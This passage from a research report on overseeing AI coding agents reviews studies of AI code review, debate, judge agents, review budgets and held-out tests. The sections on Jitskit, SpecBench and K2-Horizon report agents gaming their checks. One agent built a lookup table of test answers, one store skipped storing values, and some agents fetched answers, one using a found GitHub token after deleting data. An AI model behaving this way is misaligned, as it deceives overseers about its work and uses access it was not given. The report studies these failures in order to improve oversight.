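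No version did much better than the rest, and the prompt without extra instructions did well above average. Writing the tests before the code did poorly, as Luu had predicted with 55% confidence. The results were similar for the email protocol IMAP, with 40 runs per version.

The agents often used a technique in name only. When the prompt named a formal method, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. With property-based testing, they tended to generate random inputs that the program rejected, or to check a trivial rule. One feature of Zstd uses four streams of data, and agents tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

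Instructions may still matter. The prompt that worked best for Claude Opus 4.8 in the study by Jing and colleagues specified what to test, whereas most of Luu's prompts specified only how to test. Zstd also has a published specification, so Luu's experiment provides little evidence about requests that leave out a rule.

### Asking a model whether the code is correct

In a second experiment, Cuadron and Gupta had each of their ten models review 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart by the same author for the same request. The models could run each implementation and write tests before accepting or rejecting it. On average they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

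Seven of the models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The last column of the table shows how much of a team's code would still be wrong, at these rates, if the team kept only the changes the reviewer accepted. It assumes that agents get 20% of their changes wrong, about the share that Yu and colleagues found among patches that had passed their tests.

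| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Wrong share after review (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 20% |

Even with Opus 5.5, the best reviewer, more than half of the rejections would be false alarms.

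Using a different model as the reviewer mostly changed how strict the review was. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far more of the other models' correct code, so they were no better at telling correct code from wrong code when reviewing another model's work.

The task may have been somewhat unfair to the reviewers. Some of the wrong implementations broke behaviour an earlier request had asked for, which a reviewer could easily miss. Others may have done what their request said. In the main experiment, an AI judge attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. These cases are too few to explain why some reviewers accepted nearly everything.

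Having a model review code in a new conversation doesn't solve the problem by itself, since every review in this experiment was done that way. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a review in a new conversation was better than a second review in the conversation that had produced the work, but it did not establish whether it was better than a single review there.

### Having models argue

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. In consultancy, the usual alternative, one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. A user who asks a coding agent to defend its own patch is much like the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate with them than with a debate. In the experiments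 with human consultants, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

Debate doesn't reliably help when the judge is also an AI model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance. The human judges improved. The questions weren't about code, so the results may not apply to code review.

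*A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes DebateCoder, a version of debate for programming. Two models take turns writing code and writing tests meant to break the other's code, until code and tests agree. If both models think a loan year has 360 days, they can agree straight away. A debate about the loan would be more useful if one model had to defend 30E/360 and the other calendar days over 365. The judge would at least learn there are two readings, but would still need the loan agreement to choose between them.

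### What a message from outside repairs

Agents are better at repairing mistakes than at noticing them. After a failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent in a short message that external verification had failed, but not why. In one round of repair, five agents fixed 29% to 45% of their mistakes. After a successful repair, the next request failed no more often than it did on code that had been right from the start. Restarting in a new conversation without the message didn't help.

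When all ten agents received this message after failed requests, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points. But the repairs also increased the share of chains in which something that had worked stopped working, by 3 to 9 points.

Naming the failing tests raised the share of mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 repaired in one round from about 30% to 46% and 47%, respectively. Repeating the message without naming the tests took about three rounds to repair as many. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the mistakes remained.

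The agents coped well with occasional false alarms. When Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected correct submissions, the code still passed about 98% of the time after the agents changed it. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. The strict AI reviewers would probably be a poor source of rejection messages, because they rejected about half of the correct code and missed 40% to 55% of the wrong code.

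In the main trials, the message came from hidden tests and was always right by the benchmark's standard. A borrower or loan officer who sees a wrong result can send a similar message and also say what the result should be. For example, if they write "The interest to 1 March should be 193.97," the agent has a value that its day-count rule can't produce.

### An agent that applies numerical checks

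In *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, Yang (2026) reports much better results for a system of three agents. The first turns a scientist's request into a specification with equations, boundary conditions and the required accuracy. The second, called the judge, checks the specification and the proposed method. The third writes and runs the simulation, and the judge then checks the result.

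Before the run, the judge checks that the units are consistent, that the problem has a unique and stable solution, and that the numerical method will converge on it. Afterwards it checks things like conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits. If a check fails, the system can redesign the simulation up to three times or refuse the task.

Yang counts a silent failure when the system returns a wrong answer without warning. Without the judge, this happened in 56 of 134 cases (42%). The checks before the run reduced the number to 8, and the checks afterwards reduced it to 2 (1.5%). In one example involving medical CT scans, the unchecked program treated the scanner's views as covering 360 degrees when they covered 180, which produced an image with doubled edges. This was a domain misunderstanding because the program ran without error but was based on a false assumption about the scanner.

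Yang had used 12 of the 134 cases to design the checks and had written another 50 to probe the system's limits. The other 72 are better evidence because they came from twelve outside scientists, who had already solved them in their own research, and an independent coordinator collected them all before the system ran any. The system solved 64 of the 72 (89%), compared with 53% without the judge. It ran out of memory on two, returned one wrong answer and refused five, so the low rate of silent failures didn't come from refusing most of the work.

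The results still call for caution, partly because Yang is the sole founder of the company that develops the system. The redesigns also gave the version with the judge extra attempts, which may account for some of the gain. Most importantly for misunderstandings, the promised accuracy depends on a specification that an AI model wrote. Given 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the model wrote wrong equations for four. The judge caught all four because the units clashed or a value was physically impossible. It would probably miss a wrong coefficient with the right unit and a plausible size, like many of those Song and colleagues found.

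### What AI reviewers found in statistical analyses

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. About five students had reviewed each project, and the instructor had checked and combined their comments. Four versions of the agent Claude Code then reviewed the same reports and code, raising up to 15 points per project.

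The agents found serious errors that the students had missed. One epidemic model compared reported cases with the number of people currently infected instead of the number newly infected. In another model, the rate at which people lost immunity depended on the number infected instead of the number recovered. All four agents found both errors, and the researchers confirmed them. The first error, using the wrong quantity, is one of the five kinds of domain misunderstanding described earlier.

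However, the agents raised only about a third of the problems that the human reviewers had found. In one project, the data showed a sudden jump in infections. A student searched the news and found that a single facility had reported a backlog of about 12,000 cases, which reading the code more carefully would not have revealed. The comparison was a little unfair, though, because the agents had no internet access.

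Three of the agents worked from written guidance on what to look for. The guidance changed which errors they found, but didn't clearly increase their overlap with the human reviewers. One agent could also write guidance for its own later reviews. It wrote an overly broad rule about when two statistical models can be compared, which probably led it to criticise a comparison later for the wrong reason. A mistaken check that an agent saves can do more harm than a single mistaken comment, because the agent will apply it again.

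The study doesn't give a false alarm rate. The researchers verified selected findings but did not check most of the points that only the agents had raised. The human reviewers were students, who may have spent little time on the code.

### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from how the studies were scored. Lee and colleagues let the agents raise up to 15 points, gave credit for those that were real errors, and did not penalise the rest. Cuadron and Gupta required one verdict on each program, and half of the programs were correct. An agent could do well in the first study and badly in the second if it found something to criticise in every program but could not tell which criticisms were serious. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because both favourable studies relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is older than any of the ten reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

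The type of error probably also matters. The code for losing immunity contradicted the project's own equations, and the wrong scanner angle produced thousands of impossible negative values in the image. A reviewer can find such contradictions knowing only the project and some general rules. The 30E/360 function contains no such contradiction, so Yang's checks would most likely accept it.

Finally, Yang's system applied rules from numerical analysis every time, so its judge didn't have to decide what to check. Luu's agents had similarly powerful techniques available but chose for themselves what to test or prove, and often chose something trivial. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from having someone who knows the field choose the checks, though none of these studies tests that directly. Researchers could test it by giving reviewers matched pairs of right and wrong simulations,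 with and without Yang's checks, and counting both the errors found and the false alarms.

Giving an AI reviewer the loan agreement may therefore not be enough unless someone also tells it to compare the day counts. The reviewers in BOBA-Bench had requests that described what the hidden tests checked but still could not reliably tell right code from wrong.

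## What oversight of coding agents at scale would need

Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too hard for them to check directly. For coding agents, a reasonable aim is for a person with little time to accept and reject programs about as accurately as a domain expert who could spend all day on each one. A lender that receives hundreds of code changes a week can't show every one to a loan officer, so automatic checks have to handle most of them, and the loan officer has to spend time where those checks are weakest.

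Some of the knowledge has to come from outside the agent, because an agent that assumes the 30E/360 day-count convention will write tests and reviews that assume it too. Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers who read the same requirements check the code more closely but add no evidence that the requirements are right. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI judges looked for mistakes in code that agents had written to convert neuroscience data. They did only slightly better than chance on their own, but their balanced accuracy reached 76% when they could compare the code with an expert's solution. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mistakes they caught and the share of sound decisions they let through.

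Reviewers need evidence that someone has checked. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether weaker AI reviewers could judge patches by stronger agents. Structured but unchecked evidence led the reviewers to catch more bad patches but also reject more good ones. When given the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of six reviewers caught more bad patches and rejected fewer good ones. New work has no such results, so a team needs another trusted source, such as values that a loan officer has confirmed.

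The lender also needs to know how often its checks catch each kind of misunderstanding. An overall detection rate of 60% might mean that the checks catch every wrong unit but no missing domain cases, in which case the loan officer should spend the time looking for missing cases. The lender can estimate these rates by seeding misunderstandings of each kind and counting how many the checks catch.

Oversight also has to take little of people's time, so false alarms have to be rare and the questions people are asked have to be narrow. A loan officer can say whether 193.97 or 200.00 is right far faster than anyone can review 300 lines of code. People also have to answer before other work builds on the change, because the agents in BOBA-Bench failed more often when they built on their own undetected mistakes.

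### A review budget

These needs compete. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes in a week, and 50 of them are based on a misunderstanding of the problem. The checks correctly flag 30 of those 50 and wrongly flag 38 of the other 950. An expert takes 20 minutes to review a change and always judges it correctly.

- Flagged changes: 30 + 38 = 68, which take about 23 hours to review
- Accepted changes: 1,000 − 68 = 932, of which 20 are wrong (2.1%)
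- A random tenth of the accepted changes: 93, which take 31 hours and include about two of the 20 wrong ones

Reviewing all 1,000 changes would take 333 hours. The expert finds a misunderstanding every 45 minutes, on average, by reviewing flagged changes, compared with one every 15-plus hours by reviewing a random sample.

The sample is still useful because the lender can use it to estimate how many errors the checks miss. But one week's sample gives a poor estimate. In about one week in eight, it would contain none of the 20 wrong changes. Finding two wrong changes in the sample is compatible with anything from a few to about 70 among the 932. If the lender pooled ten such weeks and found 20 errors, it could estimate the error rate among accepted changes at between about 1.3% and 3.3%.

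The table shows what several improvements would do, leaving out the random sample.

| Improvement | Flags | Hours spent on flags | Misunderstandings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 22.7 | 20 |
| Half as many false alarms | 49 | 16.3 | 20 |
| 10 minutes per flag instead of 20 | 68 | 11.3 | 20 |
| Checks catch 80% of misunderstandings instead of 60% | 78 | 26.0 | 10 |
| Agents misunderstand 25 changes instead of 50 | 54 | 18.0 | 10 |

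Preventing misunderstandings helps most because it halves the misses and saves time, although the table doesn't count the time people spend answering the agent's questions beforehand. Better detection is the next most useful improvement, since it catches ten more misunderstandings for 3.3 extra hours of the expert's time, whereas finding ten more by enlarging the random sample would take about 155 hours. Halving the false alarms frees 6.3 hours, enough for the expert to review 19 more randomly chosen changes, but those would contain only 0.4 misunderstandings on average.

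That ranking holds only if false alarms are already fairly rare. In the review experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, GPT-6 Astra caught about 60% of the wrong implementations, the same rate as the checks in this example, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct ones. At those rates, the expert would have to review about 30 true flags and 555 false alarms a week, which would take 195 hours. A team with such a reviewer should reduce its false alarms first.

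The example also treats all errors as equally harmful. Krentsel and colleagues would match effort to risk, so a lender might sample a third of the changes that affect what borrowers pay and hardly any that affect button colours.

### When the agent can keep trying

The budget counts each change once, but an agent may write many versions before it submits one. If a wrong program passes a check 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong programs passes is:

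1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

How much this matters depends on how often the agent gets the task right. Suppose it submits the first program that passes, and correct programs always pass. If a share c of its attempts are correct, the share of submitted programs that are wrong is:

0.05 × (1 − c) / (0.05 × (1 − c) + c)

The share of submitted programs that are wrong rises from 4.8% when half the attempts are correct to 83% when only 1% of attempts are correct. The same check is therefore good enough for a task the agent mostly understands but nearly useless for one it mostly misunderstands.

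In practice, an agent's attempts are rarely independent. An agent that always uses 30E/360 will fail the strict-increase test every time. But if it sees why the test failed, it may switch to another wrong rule that passes, such as dividing by 366 in leap years.

Researchers knew this problem from automatic program repair well before coding agents existed. Repair tools changed a faulty program repeatedly until its tests passed, and some of the "repairs" deleted the feature that had failed. Researchers usually call this overfitting, because the patch fits the tests instead of the requirement.

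### The key-value store that stopped storing values

The key-value store mentioned at the start of this report is a clear case of selection pressure. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that built it, Jitskit, which uses several agents to design, write and test a key-value store for a particular workload over many rounds. In one run, Jitskit made no progress for about 12 rounds, and then throughput jumped about sixfold.

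The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed. The new program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. The result always matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness tests passed. In the researchers' main workloads, 250 million values of 100 bytes take up 25 GB, while their seeds take up 4 GB. The program could therefore keep everything in memory and avoid the much slower disk.

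No automatic check caught this. A human reviewer was surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values. If the gain had been only 10%, no one might have read the code.

Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the test values so that no program can recalculate them, and testing whether the values survive a restart. Krentsel and colleagues add that the requirements should say the store must keep whatever its users supply. Better test values alone would leave that rule unwritten, and the next version of the tests might not enforce it.

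Another of Jitskit's shortcuts is harder to judge. In a data set from Meta, the keys happened to be whole numbers with few gaps, so the program used each key directly as a position in memory. With text keys, or numbers far apart, different keys would share a position and the program would silently return wrong data. But the shortcut is a sensible optimisation if the real keys will always look like those in the data set, and Liu and colleagues would then add that constraint to the description of the workload. Because the code is the same either way, someone who knows where the keys come from has to decide whether the shortcut is acceptable.

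Jitskit now includes an auditor agent that periodically reads the code, looks for shortcuts of this kind and writes new tests to block them. The auditor reads the same task description as the other agents, so it could miss a false assumption in that description.

### How far visible tests overstate success

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared how agents performed on tests they could see and tests they couldn't, using 30 large programming tasks that ranged from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each required feature separately. The held-out tests combined those features, as ordinary use would, without adding any requirements.

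Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for bigger tasks, and its 90th percentile across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks also had large gaps.

In the most extreme case, Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever program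 scored highest on the visible tests.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database program failed when a query combined two tables and then grouped the results by a column from one of them, because the grouping code didn't recognise columns from combined tables. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores reward hacking, but the term seems too broad if it covers a program that is merely unfinished. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming.

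Neither more attempts nor more tests reliably closed the gap, and in some settings it grew as the search went on. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task increased by 25 points. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer current. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so today's gaps may be smaller.

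Unclear requests seem to make gaming more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more of it on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, although only nine of its problems were ambiguous. If this holds more widely, leaving a rule out of a request makes both misunderstanding and gaming more likely.

### Keeping some checks back

A held-out check only works if the agent can't reach it. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, an AI judge examined 500 successful runs on a set of 89 computer tasks and flagged 24 (4.8%) as gaming. In eight, the agent had read the expected answer from a script left on the machine. In four, it had downloaded the benchmark's own solution. One of those agents had accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, so it found a GitHub access token and fetched the answer from there. An instruction not to look would be weak protection.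 Lorica (2026) points out in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that telling an agent to stay out of a system is not the same as removing its credentials.

Held-out tests also need replacing, because a test no longer counts as unseen once a message has told the agent that its program failed. But BOBA-Bench showed that such messages help agents repair their mistakes. A practical compromise is to send the message, then move the test to the visible suite and add a new held-out test in its place. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes a similar plan for a benchmark of 100 expert-written tasks, of which 24 are public and 76 are held back. The plan is to add new tasks and retire public ones from time to time.

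Some checks take almost no effort to renew. A property test can draw fresh inputs for every version of a program, so the program can't pass by looking up saved answers. Confirmed values are harder to renew because each one takes an expert's time. If the lender has 20 old bank statements whose interest someone has checked against the agreement, and it uses five for each final check, it has enough for four checks.

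Held-out tests with new inputs don't help detect a misunderstanding if they and the visible tests share the program's wrong rule, because the program will then score the same on both. A small gap between the two scores therefore shows that the program hasn't overfitted the visible tests, but not that the tests use the right rule.

### Learning from use, and harms that cannot wait

Since no set of checks before release will be complete, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the usual cycle of writing and testing. It starts when evidence from testing or use casts doubt on a program, and it has five steps:

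1. Save what is needed to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the fault is in the program, the requirements, the picture of the world behind the tests, the evaluator or a safeguard.
3. Correct whatever was at fault.
4. Run the cycle of writing and testing again.
5. Release the new version gradually, with limits on who is affected, conditions for stopping and a tested way back.

Suppose a borrower complains about being charged 200.00 on 1 March 2025. In the second step, the team would find that the request never stated how to count days. Rather than only correct that bill or add a test for that date, as a hurried team might, it would add the 365-day rule to the requirements, have the evaluator check other dates and then let the agent rewrite the function. Krentsel and colleagues would also have the lesson recorded, along with its evidence, its owner and the cases it covers. The record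 needs to list those cases because the lender may later issue agreements with a different rule, and an agent that applied the old lesson to them would use the wrong day count again.

Evidence from use comes too late to prevent some harms. At Moonwell, the money was gone long before the correction took effect. Krentsel and colleagues accept this and recommend that agents take only reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question, and that people explicitly approve anything irreversible. They also suggest running a new version on copies of real traffic before its output affects anyone. At Moonwell, this could have shown a price of $1.12 beside an old price of about $2,200 before any bot could act on it.

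Running the new software on copies won't reveal a misunderstanding if the old software was built on the same one. Use may also produce no evidence when the harm is small and spread out. Few borrowers will recalculate their interest to find an extra 6.03, and those who pay 3.84 too little have no reason to complain. The lender would have to look for such errors itself, for example by checking a few bills against the agreements every month.

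Software can also refer a new kind of case to a person. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 and should ask a person before it pays its first four-figure refund. A loan program could do the same for its first loan whose term includes 29 February. This takes little of an expert's time, and the expert is consulted before any harm is done. The method fails if nobody has recognised that the new case differs in a way that matters.

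### An experiment that would test the whole

Researchers could test this kind of oversight with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It uses an AI model that is more capable at a task than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less knowledgeable group supervises the model using the method being tested, and researchers measure how closely that group's judgments match the experts'. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

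For coding agents, the participants could be programmers who don't know the domain. They would judge programs that all pass their visible tests, some of them correct and some with seeded misunderstandings. Different groups would get different help:

| Group | What they can use |
|---|---|
| Programmers, no help | The request, the code and the passing tests |
| Programmers with documents | The same, plus the loan agreement or its equivalent |
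| Programmers with an AI reviewer | The same documents, plus the reviewer's verdict |
| Programmers with the full set of checks | The same documents, plus a list of assumptions with sources, inputs that separate rival rules, and property and metamorphic tests |
| Domain experts | The documents, the full set of checks and as much time as they want |

Comparing the groups would show whether the checks help programmers more than the agreement alone does. If programmers catch 40% of the misunderstandings with only the documents and 70% with the checks, and experts catch 90%, the checks close 60% of the gap between programmers and experts. The researchers would also have to record how long each group took and count its false alarms, since a group that rejected everything would catch every misunderstanding.

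Other domain experts should decide beforehand which programs are wrong. Cotra wants the experts to take no part in training the model, and for the same reason these experts shouldn't write the checks or the lists of assumptions. If they did, the experiment would measure how well programmers can follow an expert's hints.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on code, but *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with a setup close to that of the first group. In the study, 36 programmers used a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the provided checks but broke one of the written requirements. For example, one program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

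The participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The main difficulty was knowing what to test. They examined a risk related to the task's requirements in only 40 of the 71 cases, produced evidence of the defect in 35 of those, and recognised it in 30. In many of the other cases, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the billing error, because the balance should have been zero. Inputs that separate rival readings are meant to supply this kind of test, but the study did not include them.

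Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants fixed half of the defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between, though this comparison involves few people. Both results suggest that people check more carefully when they have just seen an error, so an experiment in which half the programs are wrong would probably make every method look more effective than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it hard to help human judges who can see the output of an AI that is right most of the time, which is the normal situation with coding agents.

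A study needs more judgments if wrong programs are rare. It would need about 95 judgments of wrong programs per group to distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence. If one program in ten were wrong, each group would need about 950 judgments in total, and even more because judgments by the same person are not independent.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of small questions. It applied sandwiching to written requirements for 37 websites. The system divided each project into small decisions and asked the user to choose or rank options, or answer "don't know". With GPT-5, the resulting documents met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. For business rules, the part most relevant to domain misunderstandings, the share rose from 51% to 62% with GPT-5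 but only from 59% to 60% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the users were simulated by an AI model that had the full requirements, so it could recognise the right option more reliably than many real clients.

An experiment with only seeded errors would still miss the misunderstandings that nobody has thought of. The researchers could add programs that agents wrote for real requests and have the experts examine them without time limits. Some would contain errors that no one planted, and the share of those errors that the checks detected would be the best available estimate of how the checks perform in ordinary work.
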